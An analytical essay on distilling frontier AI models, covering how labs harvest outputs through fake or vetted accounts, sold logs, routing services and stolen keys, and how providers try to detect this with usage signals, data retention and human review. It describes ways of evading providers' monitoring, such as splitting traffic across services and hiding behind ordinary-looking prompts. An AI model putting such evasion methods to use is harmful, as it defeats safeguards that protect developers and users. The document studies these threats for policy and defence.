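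In an experiment from July 2026, CTGT, a company that sells AI to financial firms, trained open American models to reason about finance, using the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash as a teacher. The company's paper, *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), reports that its specialised model scored 83.6 per cent on a financial reasoning test, against 81.9 per cent for the much larger Kimi K3. It also reports that a student trained on its own outputs reached the same score as one taught by the stronger DeepSeek model. On this test at least, the teacher seems to have contributed nothing that careful training on the subject could not.

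Yu and colleagues also tested whether the students copied censorship from their teacher, DeepSeek's model. Across 76 pairs of questions, the teacher was 45 points more censored on subjects sensitive in China than on matched controls. The students learned finance from it but stayed as uncensored as the American model they started from. A student does not automatically copy all of its teacher's traits, and it is most likely to learn what the examples demonstrate. CTGT has a commercial interest in both results, since it sells specialised models and its customers worry about Chinese ones, but it has released the data for others to check.

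CTGT's finance score fits Lu's broader observation that small models with strong training often beat larger generalists in the field they were trained for. Lambert is sceptical about distillation in general but agrees that it can massively improve some capabilities, particularly for a developer that lacks its own full training process in that area.

A single verified customer can obtain more than enough data to teach a student model one narrow skill. Ten thousand coding solutions of 10,000 tokens each total 100 million tokens, which would cost $2,000 at the assumed price and equal one day of the example office's replies. A provider would struggle to notice that amount from the bill alone. The distiller is limited by its ability to write good questions, recognise bad answers and find a student model that already has most of the underlying knowledge. The evidence is much stronger for mathematics,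 coding and finance than for the hardest cyber work, where open student models may still lack that knowledge.

### Approaching a frontier model overall

Experts disagree about how much distillation contributes to a frontier model's general ability. CNAS infers that the gains are large, reasoning that the accused firms have technical skill, plenty of money and fierce competitors, and that distilling for little benefit "would be a remarkable strategic error". *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) calls distillation a major driver of the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models. It cites a Stanford report in which the gap on the Arena leaderboard fell from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent.

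The firms' behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks, because the data is cheap compared with a training run. CNAS itself puts the cost of training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars. Even at full price, 150 to 400 billion tokens would add a few per cent to that, and the firms often bought through resellers at a steep discount. A sensible company would pay this much even for a modest improvement.

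CNAS offers further evidence. A researcher at Fudan University said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that distillation is widespread. These remarks show that people in the industry think distillation matters. Epoch AI provides more direct evidence. It found that distillation meaningfully improved publicly available models on specific benchmarks, though this doesn't show how much of a leading lab's overall progress came from distillation. China also has a less developed industry for producing expert training data, so its labs may be using American models to get the kind of data that American labs buy from contractors.

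Lambert expects less because the best models now depend on large amounts of reinforcement learning. Most of the computation in that training goes into the student's own attempts at the problems, which another model's answers can't replace. Researchers have also seen many cases in which training on a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made a student worse. He sees distillation mainly as a way to get more computing power, which appeals to Chinese labs because they can't buy enough chips, but he doubts that it is a crucial factor in their results.

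CNAS responds to the point about reinforcement learning by arguing that a student model that first imitates good solutions can later solve more problems. It then learns from solving harder problems and develops better strategies, which its developer can use to train the next model. If this is right, a modest amount of copied data could eventually have a large effect.

On both views, a teacher's answers improve the student's starting point, but the student's developer still has to pay for the reinforcement learning. They differ on how much a better start is worth once that learning is finished. OpenAI's study offers a small hint, since a small amount of reinforcement learning was enough to overturn the advantage of exact traces at smaller budgets. If that holds for larger models, the training a lab does after imitation matters more than the quality of its copied data.

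The gap between American and Chinese models cannot settle the dispute, because the gap in the Arena scores that Elbaum cites would narrow in the same way if Chinese labs had got better at training models. Chinese industry sources also credit better algorithms and architecture, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, and Fedasiuk thinks that distillation explains less than participants in Washington's debate assume. CNAS concedes that the pattern of strengths is ambiguous too. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than on abstract puzzles, which could be because they copied the skills that are easiest to extract or because their developers concentrated on skills that make money.

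Properly measuring the effect of distilled data would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without that data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Even the labs may find the effect hard to determine. Lambert describes in Interconnects how a developer might use a closed model to build a small data-processing model, use the small model to produce a large dataset, and train a third model on that dataset. It is unclear whether the third model counts as a copy of the first.

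Both sides have a stake in the argument. Lambert's Olmo models learned partly from closed models, so he has a reason to want distillation to stay respectable, and CNAS is arguing for government action. Lambert's argument that distillation alone cannot bring a lab to the frontier seems stronger, because nobody has shown how to avoid the cost of reinforcement learning. He does not rule out a student model overtaking its teacher, and notes that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was once ahead of its larger Opus, probably in part because Anthropic had distilled it well.

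One verified customer has worse prospects than the labs in these reports, which used thousands of accounts and often several American models. The example office would take 300 days to collect 150 billion tokens from its spare quota, but OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 in under three months. By the end of that period, much of the office's data would come from models that were no longer the best.

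Such a dataset could still help a lab that has a strong model and the computing power to keep training it. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that a student model's capability depends partly on the number of outputs and partly on the computing power available for training. Most vetted customers have the outputs but far too little computing power to use them this way. A bank could not build a rival to Astra from its saved replies, but they could be worth a few million dollars to a company already trying to build one.

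## The customer, its contractors and the stolen account

A company training a rival model could get the replies a developer's model gives to a verified bank in several ways. The bank's managers could sell them, a contractor or service that handles the bank's requests could keep copies and pass them on, or a thief could use the bank's access key to collect new ones. The developer vetted only the bank, and the bank's intentions matter only if its managers sold the replies.

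### When the customer breaks its terms

A company can apply for access intending to copy the model. An established bank or hospital is less likely to try this than a shell company like the one Anthropic linked to MiniMax, because it has much more to lose if the developer finds out.

A change of plan after admission is harder to guard against, because nobody has to lie. A software company might apply for a security model to check its own code. A year later, a new chief executive who wants to cut the AI bill might tell the engineers to train their own model, or an AI developer might buy the company and acquire its archive of the security model's replies.

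With its coding agents, the example office of 10,000 people receives about 290 million tokens a day, so its archive could reach 72.5 billion tokens in a year of 250 working days. That is nearly half the low end of Lambert's estimate for the February campaigns. Much of the archive would be repetitive, but Anthropic says its research found significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the labs had harvested. It says the research also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic gave no figures for either finding, so it is hard to say how large an archive would have to be to produce these effects.

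A large company may also have no single intention to assess. The head of security might apply for access to find software flaws, while a data science team has the model's saved replies and a computing budget. If that team trains a model on those replies without asking the lawyers, the company has broken its terms even though the applicant was honest.

The provider can notice the distillation only if the team needs new replies. Its requests may then become more numerous, more alike or unrelated to the work the company declared. If the team trains on replies it already has, the provider receives no new requests, and only people inside the company can object.

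The hardest case begins with an insurer using a frontier model to sort 50,000 claims letters by type and urgency. It then trains a small model on the results, because the small model is cheaper and can run on the insurer's own computers. Few people would call this copying, and the developer may well have permitted it, since OpenAI has sold tools for this sort of thing.

Two years later the insurer sells the small model to other insurers, or sells its whole claims department to a software company. The frontier model's developer could argue that an internal tool has become a competing product. The insurer could reply that a program for sorting claims letters doesn't compete with any general model, and that it had no plan to sell the program when it trained it. The insurer seems to have the better argument, since the buyer gets one narrow skill. The developer's argument would be much stronger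 if the small model were a coding assistant trained on several years of programmers' sessions, because coding assistants are a large part of what AI companies sell.

The buyer can also train other models on the small model's outputs. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has acquired an American model's abilities, others can freely distil from that developer's models. The same would be true of the insurer's model, although each round of distillation would probably lose some quality. The original developer would have no record of this second distillation, because the requests would go to the buyer's computers.

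The insurer's engineers and the lawyers who review the deal are best placed to notice the sale, and a careful buyer would also ask where the training data came from. None of them has much reason to tell the frontier model's developer. No question would have helped when the developer vetted the insurer, because the insurer had not yet thought of selling.

### Sold conversations

Contractors often work inside a customer's account. A bank might hire a consultancy to modernise its payment software and let the consultancy's programmers use the bank's API key. The consultancy's tools may then record each prompt and reply to help with debugging and billing. Someone at the consultancy, or at the company that makes the tools, could sell those records.

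The requests in such a log come from the bank's real work and arrive at normal times and in normal amounts, unlike the traffic from the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February. The copying starts when somebody sells the log, and the provider cannot see the sale.

Several reports of this trade appeared in September 2026. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported that foreign actors had bought logs of conversations from legitimate accounts, which he considered harder to stop than direct attacks. He relied on a Bloomberg report, so his article and others that repeat Bloomberg's reporting add no independent evidence.

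Anthropic's September report gives firmer support because it names a buyer, SenseTime, whose vendors had obtained transcripts from applications and routing services. SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor its training runs, which may be how Anthropic learned about the purchases. Anthropic might have found no evidence of a lab that bought the same transcripts but ran its training without Claude.

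Anthropic adds that proxy services often save their users' exchanges without telling them, and that some sell the exchanges to AI labs. Many of these users are probably people in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude, so this practice is poor evidence about banks and hospitals. But it does show that there is a market for saved exchanges, and a dishonest contractor could sell to the same buyers.

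Someone who buys a log cannot choose the questions, so the log is less useful than a set of prompts designed to teach one skill. But real questions are valuable in themselves. Xiaomi saved its own customers' sessions with its MiMo models and put them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects Xiaomi launched one of these models with a free trial partly to gather such sessions, since most of Xiaomi's requests to Claude began as the trial was ending. A log of conversations with Claude already contains both the real questions and Claude's answers.

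### Routing services

The provider may be unable to see the name of the company that sent a request if the request came through a routing service. These services, such as OpenRouter and Eden AI, give application developers one API for many companies' models. A developer may use one to get the cheapest model for each task, or to have a backup when one provider's service fails.

When an application sends a question to a routing service, the service picks a model and passes the question on. CNAS explains that the service can use its own credentials and network address to do this. A request from a Chinese lab that goes through OpenRouter therefore looks to the model's provider like any other OpenRouter request. The service can also split one user's requests among several providers, so none of them sees the total volume.

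The routing service has records connecting a request to a user, but CNAS says the service has no obligation to share them. OpenRouter offers a setting that restricts requests to models whose developers permit distillation. Users choose whether to turn it on, so it helps companies that want to follow the rules but doesn't prevent deliberate violations.

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), is harsher. It describes the aggregators' removal of user metadata as a way "to avoid detection", which may be true of some aggregators. CNAS thinks the commercial routing services help distillers unintentionally, and this seems a better description of a business whose ordinary customers just want one API key and one bill.

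In its letter to the House committee, OpenAI also complained about networks of unauthorised resellers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. CNAS found that one reseller, CloseAI, lists the cost of bans among its ordinary business expenses and claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients. The client list is CloseAI's own advertising, so it is weak evidence about those companies.

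Companies can also run routing software themselves. LiteLLM, for example, is free to install, and a bank could use it to share one account among its programmers. So the provider cannot treat using a router as a sign of bad intent. But a distiller could use the same software, and then no outside service would have records to hand over.

If a routing service is the vetted customer, the provider knows that the service is a real company with real owners. The provider learns about the service's thousands of users only if the service checks them too and passes on what it finds.

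### Verified people who never meet the user

Individuals can also open accounts for unknown users, and some do it for very little money. Cheng's *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers* describes resellers who travelled through Indonesia in late 2026 looking for people to register and verify Claude accounts for customers in China. One 24-year-old woman earned 16,000 rupiah (about $1) for opening an account and buying a subscription. A university student recruited about 20 people and received 50,000 rupiah (about $3) per completed job, of which she kept 20,000.

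These prices weaken the case for identity checks somewhat. If each of the 5,380 accounts in Moonshot's relay had needed a different person, paying the recruits and their recruiters a combined $3 per account would have cost about $16,000. The brokers' own costs and the subscriptions would be extra, and finding thousands of willing people takes time, but a lab that is paying for large training runs could easily afford the expense.

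Neither woman knew who would use the accounts. If Anthropic had asked the 24-year-old about her intentions, she could have truthfully said that she needed the money. Other people had plans for the account, and perhaps even the brokers did not know what they were planning.

Cheng's evidence concerns ordinary subscriptions. He says some developers in mainland China pay resellers for access to Claude, and many of them presumably want it for writing software. The scheme would also be much harder to use for a vetted programme that asks researchers for a record of reporting software flaws, because someone with that record would probably want more than three dollars and has a reputation to protect.

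### Data vendors

AI labs buy much of their training data from specialist companies. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, Chinese labs buy about $500 million worth from American vendors, including Mercor, Surge AI, AfterQuery and Turing. ChinaTalk found at least nine American companies in this business.

Some critics go further and claim that vendors use frontier models to generate the data. If so, a Chinese lab that cannot get an account with Anthropic or OpenAI could still buy their models' outputs from an American company that has one.

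ChinaTalk's findings do not establish this. The vendors' products include reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises a task and gets a score. A vendor might build a copy of PowerPoint and pay management consultants to write a marking guide for good slides. The student model makes slides, receives rewards based on the guide, and gradually improves. For coding, vendors buy companies' code along with the history of its bugs and repairs. A student can learn from either environment without seeing any replies from a teacher model, so ChinaTalk treats these sales as different from distillation.

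The difference is less clear if a frontier model helped to build the environment. A vendor could have Claude write the tasks, sample solutions or marking guide, and pay experts only to check them. Anthropic caught Chinese labs using Claude directly for similar work. Zhipu had it write tasks, solutions and tests, and Alibaba used it to help develop reinforcement learning environments. Vendors would save money by doing the same, which makes the claim plausible, but this is not evidence that any vendor has sold a frontier model's outputs to a Chinese lab. Proving that would take a vendor's records or a dataset with a traceable origin.

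A training-data vendor would be hard for any scheme to vet. It is a real company with an ordinary reason to use models heavily, and American labs buy from the same industry. It could truthfully declare that it produces training data for clients, but the provider would then need to know who those clients are, and the list may change every month. If a client is distilling, the vendor may have intended only to fill an order.

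### Stolen keys

The AI provider's service treats anyone who holds a customer's access key as that customer. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen credentials for Azure OpenAI, the product through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's models. The defendants, part of a group known as Storm-2139, were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. CNAS includes the case in its account of the supply chain for distillation, but the group resold the access for making deepfake images of people without their consent. The case shows that criminals can sell a legitimate company's access to strangers, but it is not evidence that buyers used that access to collect training data.

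Anthropic's September report has a similar case. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, obtained a company's AI keys by breaking into its software vendors. Over roughly three weeks, they used one of the keys to compromise a French retail chain, probe an identity service and work on a website for selling stolen card details. Even a customer that guarded its own computers well could have lost its keys this way.

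Three weeks would have been long enough to collect a useful dataset. In the example office, somebody using only the spare quota of 500 million tokens a day would have 10.5 billion tokens after 21 days, compared with 6.4 billion in DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning set. At the assumed price of $20 per million tokens, this would add $210,000 to the office's bill. The customer may well be the first to notice a theft this large, if somebody checks the bills, but it could easily miss the $2,000 cost of a narrow dataset.

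Someone who steals thousands of keys at once could obtain a vetted customer's key without targeting that customer. One of the suspected affiliates downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys and passwords that programmers had left in the code. Compromised accounts for AI services are also sold in underground markets, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, which relays a CNBC report.

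There is some evidence that distillers use stolen keys, since the proxy services that carry the labs' requests often rely on them. Anthropic did not say what shares of the labs' exchanges came through stolen keys and through fake accounts, or whether any victims belonged to a vetted programme.

Some customers of the same kind of proxy service have no interest in training a model. A Chinese app studio used one to run more than 20 dating apps, on which Claude played 4,700 invented people and talked to at least 25,000 real ones in two weeks. So a provider that discovers stolen or resold access still has to find out from the requests what the access was for.

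### Vetting an innocent customer

Even a developer that could read applicants' minds could admit a customer whose account is later used to copy its model. Suppose a hospital wants to protect its patient records and has no interest in building an AI model. The developer would be right to admit it, even if a contractor sold the hospital's logs the following year or a thief got hold of its key. Mind-reading would catch an applicant that already planned to copy the model, but it would miss a company that changed its plans later.

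Some admission questions that are not about intent could help reduce the risk from contractors and thieves. A developer can ask where a customer keeps its keys, which outside firms can see the model's replies, and how long anyone stores those replies. Anthropic's security requirements for the organisations that joined Glasswing in June are a step in this direction. Better security makes theft harder, but it does less to prevent misuse by a contractor who needs to read the replies to do the job.

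Bans also work less well when the customer is innocent. If the provider bans a hospital whose key was stolen, the hospital loses a tool it needs, while the thief can switch to another customer's key.

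## Telling distillation from ordinary use inside one account

Providers can keep monitoring a customer after admitting it, which might catch a company that changes its plans or a thief who steals its key. But links between fake accounts helped expose the reported campaigns, and providers won't find such links when a genuine company uses its own account.

### Four kinds of signal

CNAS sorts the evidence available to a provider into four kinds of signal. Prompt signals are what the customer asks for and what the model returns. Identity signals include the access key, the age of the account, its email and billing addresses, and the payment method. Network signals show where requests come from, such as an office or a home connection, and whether the location matches the country on the account. Behavioural signals are patterns that build up over time, such as request volume, one template recurring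 across many accounts, or a sudden move to a newly released model.

How much each signal reveals depends on who is distilling:

| Signal | Network of fake accounts | Thief using a genuine customer's key | Genuine customer using its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Invented names, shared payment methods | Looks correct | Looks correct |
| Network | Proxies, mismatched countries | Often an unfamiliar address | The customer's usual offices |
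| Behaviour | One pattern across many accounts | A sudden change in one account | Perhaps a rise in volume, perhaps nothing |
| Prompt | Many similar requests on a narrow subject | The same, alongside the staff's work | The same, alongside the staff's work |

Identity and network signals are almost useless for the cases in the last column. In February Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods, identical request patterns and coordinated timing, which suggested that someone was spreading one workload across them. But a bank's departments also share a payment method, and its software may well spread work across several access keys.

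Behavioural signals still provide some evidence, because a provider can compare a customer's current use with its past use. If a law firm sends 5,000 requests a day for a year and then suddenly sends 500,000, the provider has a good reason to ask why. But the firm may have launched a new product, and a customer that distils from its first day has no history of ordinary use for comparison. The provider would have to compare that customer's use with that of similar firms or with its declared purpose.

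Prompts are the hardest signal to hide, and CNAS points out that even the proxy services that resell access can't hide them, because a request has to reach the model to get a reply. But the prompts often look innocent. Anthropic published an approximation of one that it had seen distillers use, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights supported by complete reasoning. Anthropic conceded that this prompt may seem benign on its own, and became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. But a retailer's reporting tool could send much the same prompt just as often from one account, because a programmer writes the instruction once and the software reuses it.

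Anthropic had the same difficulty with a different kind of misuse. The Chinese studio that ran dating apps with invented people generated about 2.36 million messages with Claude in two weeks. Its instructions read like those of an ordinary roleplay or companion app, and Anthropic says that no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money. Most of the studio's accounts were linked to Chinese proxy networks, which gave Anthropic another way to find them, but a company working under its own name would not have had that link.

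### Legitimate work that looks like distillation

Anthropic's hallmarks of a distillation campaign are very high volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is especially valuable for training an AI model. An insurer that sorts 50,000 claims letters meets the first two, since it sends the same instruction 50,000 times. It should not meet the third, because AI labs don't need a model that sorts claims. But the third hallmark doesn't distinguish distillation from ordinary use at software companies, because their ordinary work is coding, one of the skills that distillers want most.

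Companies also test models before they buy them. A bank might put the same 5,000 difficult questions to four models, and do it again on the day a new one comes out. To the provider, this resembles MiniMax's rapid switch to a new Claude model. The bank, though, repeats its questions so that it can compare scores, while a distiller needs each answer only once and moves on to new questions. The bank's test is also small compared with the reported campaigns, but Shanghai researchers trained a Qwen model on only about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1. Someone at the bank could use the answers from a single round of testing as a narrow training set without changing the requests.

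Grading for distillation is harder to tell from ordinary use. The bank may ask a frontier model to score its customer service chatbot's replies against a list of criteria. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against criteria, and used the grades as rewards for reinforcement learning. Zhipu used Claude to judge outputs and to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Over ten days in June, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in Zhipu's cleaning process and attributed more than 3 million exchanges to the company in total.

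When a customer uses the model to grade text, the best clue is probably the text itself. A student model in training attempts the same problem many times and improves over the following days, while a chatbot in daily use answers each user once. However, a bank testing 30 versions of its chatbot before launch would send similar text. If the bank then trains the chatbot on the scores, it is distilling, though perhaps with permission.

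Software testers and distillers both ask for invented data. A firm building a system for patient records can't use real patients' files in its tests, so it might ask for 20,000 fictional ones. Anthropic describes labs generating tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning, and Xiaomi had Claude write both sides of conversations between a programmer and a model. These distillation requests are easy to tell apart from a request for fictional patient records in a fixed format, but not from a request for fictional conversations to test a coding assistant.

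CNAS thinks the four signals can separate adversarial distillation from legitimate distillation. This is plausible under its definition, because the signals can expose a foreign lab using a false name. But they can't show whether a genuine customer has permission to distill, so the provider has to check its contracts. The provider could keep a list of approved distillation projects so that it expects their traffic, but a customer with one approved project could run a second, unapproved one alongside it.

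The most useful remaining clue may be the pattern across an account's requests. Ordinary work follows the needs of a business and tends to be repetitive and uneven. Someone building a training set usually wants to cover a skill thoroughly, with problems of many types and levels of difficulty. A provider can see this only by looking at many requests together, so it needs access to the requests and a record of them.

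### Who can see the requests

According to CNAS, a developer can see nearly all four kinds of signal when a customer uses the developer's own service. It can't see what the same customer sends elsewhere, such as to the same model through Microsoft or Amazon.

When a customer uses a model through a cloud host, the host's privacy promises can prevent the model's developer from seeing the requests. CNAS quotes a promise from Amazon's cloud business that "users' inputs and model outputs are not shared with any model providers". The host can see the requests, but its privacy commitments may restrict what its staff can do with them. CNAS adds that a cloud company's security, safety and sales teams may each have part of the relevant information, and that the company's contracts with developers can leave it unclear who is responsible for stopping distillation.

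Cloud hosts also have less reason to look for distillation. They earn money from use, and they offer models from many developers, including DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. Anthropic or OpenAI loses an advantage over its competitors when its model is copied, but a host can sell the copy too.

A host, unlike a developer, could in principle notice that a heavy user of a frontier model has also started renting chips to train its own model. This would be weak evidence of distillation, because many companies do both for unrelated reasons and the bill does not show what data went into the training.

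OpenAI has acknowledged that its models were not equally protected on every host. Tom's Hardware reports that the company's next step after the July campaign was to give models hosted by partners the same protections as its own tools.

CNAS wants providers to share signals. They could compare hashes, which are short codes computed from prompts, to find out whether they had received the same or similar text without showing it to each other. Companies are cautious about this because an American law, the Stored Communications Act, restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers' content and records. CNAS says it is unsettled how the Act applies to this kind of sharing.

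Hashes would help detect a campaign spread over several providers. They would also produce matches for the bank that put its 5,000 questions to four models, so a match would still need an explanation.

### Data retention

Some large customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's replies. The provider can still check each request automatically as it arrives and count tokens for billing. But it can't compare this week's requests with last month's, and that comparison provides most of the remaining evidence when the account belongs to a genuine customer.

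In its September report, Anthropic lists abuse of zero retention among the ways state-linked biology researchers avoided its controls. It concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work with both good and bad uses, and that safe access also requires retained data and signals about the account and institution. This applies only partly to distillation, because a genuine company's account signals look fine whether or not it is distilling, so detection has to rely mostly on the retained data.

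In June, Anthropic began requiring all traffic on its Mythos and Fable models to be retained for 30 days. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company wanted to spot new kinds of cyberattack and promised not to train on the data. The rule did not cover the latest version of Opus, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

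Customers disliked the rule. Palantir pressed for irrevocable guarantees of zero data retention, Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive work, and Booz Allen barred its staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for security work on proprietary software, according to Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns*. Their concern is reasonable, since prompts can contain a company's most valuable code. But the normal traffic of firms this large could also hide the most distillation, and these firms have the most power to negotiate for privacy.

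Steven Swift of the security firm Suzu Labs told the magazine that adequate safeguards are practically impossible to build without logs, and that developers would gain little from offering true zero retention. Metz reports that OpenAI nevertheless offers zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models. It is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts and replies from OpenAI even while its model was processing them. OpenAI could then monitor use only if its checks could run inside the same sealed system.

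Anthropic announced a compromise in September and began releasing it on 23 November as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers must still keep their Mythos and Fable prompts and replies for 30 days, but they can store them on their own cloud service and hold the encryption keys. The controls also work for customers who reach the models through a cloud provider, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

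Anthropic's most restricted model requires data retention, though Anthropic may never see the records. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the cloud service will occasionally use Anthropic's software to run 15-minute scans of the stored data. If a scan finds a possible problem, the customer gets an alert with details of the conversations and decides how to respond. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't see the related data.

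This arrangement suits a customer whose key has been stolen, because the customer wants to know and can act at once. It suits the provider much less when the customer itself is distilling, because the detailed alert goes to the distiller. Anthropic could ask the customer for an explanation, but would have to judge the answer without the transcripts unless the contract let it inspect them.

Turow also said the scans search for sophisticated attacks, and a training set built from ordinary coding questions contains no attack. The software might also look for distillation, but nothing he said suggests that it does.

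Even with the 30-day limit, there should be plenty of data to show a pattern if anyone were looking for one. The example office of 10,000 people would need 300 days to collect 150 billion tokens from its spare quota, so any 30-day window would contain about a tenth of the collection, or 15 billion tokens.

### Detections, bans and refused business

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results from their monitoring. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. According to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, this figure is based on a narrower measure, the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted, which fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

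The figure therefore covers only hidden reasoning traces, not ordinary output. If a lab stopped trying to extract traces and saved ordinary answers instead, Anthropic's figure would improve even though the lab was still distilling. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that Anthropic took the measurements itself, on its own platform and without an independent audit, and that distillers may have moved to other providers.

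Anthropic also reported a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent for the classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. Since the classifier screens requests, this most likely means that it wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests. The rate does not measure how many honest accounts or organisations Anthropic wrongly suspects, or how well anyone can recognise a customer who sends ordinary requests and trains on the replies, which is probably a harder task.

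The company said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. KultureGeek adds that some bans came less than two hours after an operation began. For scale, Anthropic (2026) reported on its Transparency Hub that it banned 1.45 million accounts for all reasons in the second half of 2025. If the distillation figure were 50,000, it would equal about 3 per cent of that total, although the two figures cover different periods.

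Anthropic has also acknowledged turning away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. At the assumed price of $20 per million output tokens, two trillion tokens would bring in $40 million, or less if much of the traffic was cheaper input. Some of it might have brought in nothing, because these networks often pay with stolen cards.

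This is decent evidence that Anthropic will refuse money from fake accounts. A large enterprise customer is harder to refuse because it pays its bills, employs lawyers and can switch to a competitor.

OpenAI also reports its enforcement by number of accounts. In November, according to OKdiario, it said that it had acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in response to distillation campaigns, and that the pace had risen markedly over the summer. The rise could mean more distillation, better detection or both. OpenAI looks for both individual suspicious requests and coordinated campaigns, and when it confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network of accounts.

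Because operators replace banned accounts, the weekly totals are weak evidence of how many labs are involved. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report belonged to three labs. Both companies' totals are self-reported, and neither shows how many of the accounts, if any, belonged to genuine, correctly identified companies.

### Ten distillers among 10,000 organisations

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong about half the organisations it flags. Suppose a provider has 10,000 verified organisations as customers and 10 of them are distilling. Its detector finds nine of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other 9,990, so about 10 of the 19 organisations it flags are innocent.

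If the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent instead, the list has about 100 innocent organisations and the same nine distillers, so only one name in 12 is a distiller. Honest customers outnumber distillers by 999 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces many false alarms.

These percentages count organisations, so Anthropic's rate of 0.1 per cent can't simply be substituted for them. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the example office's 200,000 daily exchanges, it would raise 200 false alarms a day about this one honest company. If the errors occurred at random, a firm with only 1,000 exchanges a day would still have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm each day.

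A provider could avoid this by flagging an organisation only when at least, say, 2 per cent of its requests look suspicious. Random errors would almost never reach that level in a large account. But the errors probably won't be random. They are likely to be concentrated in companies whose work resembles distillation, such as a firm whose main business is grading chatbots, so the same few customers would be flagged repeatedly.

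The assumption that the detector finds nine distillers in 10 is generous too. A developer can test a classifier for trace extraction by attempting the extraction itself, but there are no public cases of genuine companies distilling, so it cannot use them to learn what such traffic looks like. If the detector found only three of the 10, with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the list would contain three distillers and 10 innocent organisations. CNAS suggests that providers jointly pay for friendly attacks on their platforms. These attacks could include a volunteer company that distils with permission while the monitoring team tries to spot it.

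### Review by people

False alarms do much less harm if an alarm leads to a question instead of a ban. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes the same idea in software. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one that uses more. More false positives are acceptable from the first classifier because it escalates suspicious exchanges instead of refusing them. A human reviewer could be a further stage.

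In the worse example above, the provider has to review about 109 organisations. At two working days each, that takes 218 days, or roughly a year's work for one person, which any frontier developer can afford. The vetted programmes have also been much smaller than 10,000 organisations. Glasswing had around 200 after its June expansion, so a detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent would produce about two false alarms. With so few members, Anthropic could have someone talk to each of them instead of using a detector.

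The open tiers will be larger. If they grow to 200,000 customers, as Anthropic's forecast suggests they might, a false positive rate of 1 per cent would produce 2,000 false alarms. Reviewing them would take 4,000 days, or about 16 people working full time for a year. That is expensive but feasible, at least if the provider runs the check only once a year.

Reviewers would have more trouble with the evidence than with the number of cases, because under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards they would have an alert but no transcripts. Asking the customer for an explanation would resolve many cases, since the insurer can show its claims letters and the testing firm can show its software. But a company that is distilling can say it is evaluating models, and that may be true of part of its traffic. Human review is therefore likely to be better at clearing honest customers than at exposing a careful dishonest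 one.

Anthropic's automatic penalties leave less room for this kind of conversation. Besides bans, they include usage caps and, since 24 September, charges for some blocked requests. KultureGeek observes that customers the filters wrongly catch may find the charges hard to accept. The charges make sense against a proxy network that tries thousands of variations until one works, but a hospital wrongly flagged for an unusual workload would be charged for Anthropic's mistake.

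## Asking customers what they will use the model for

When a reviewer asks a flagged customer to explain its traffic, the reviewer needs an earlier statement of purpose to compare the explanation with. If a bank said in its application that 40 engineers would use the model to review its payment software, the reviewer can check whether they are doing that. The vetted programmes ask applicants about purpose, though mainly to keep out people planning cyberattacks or dangerous biological work.

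### What the applications ask

| Programme | Intended use | Who may use it | Safeguards the applicant needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber | What the security team does and how it will use Claude | No default limit in Defense Access, up to 75 people in Red Team Access, up to 25 in Specialized Access | Multi-factor login and weekly replacement of access keys; higher tiers add background checks and company-controlled devices |
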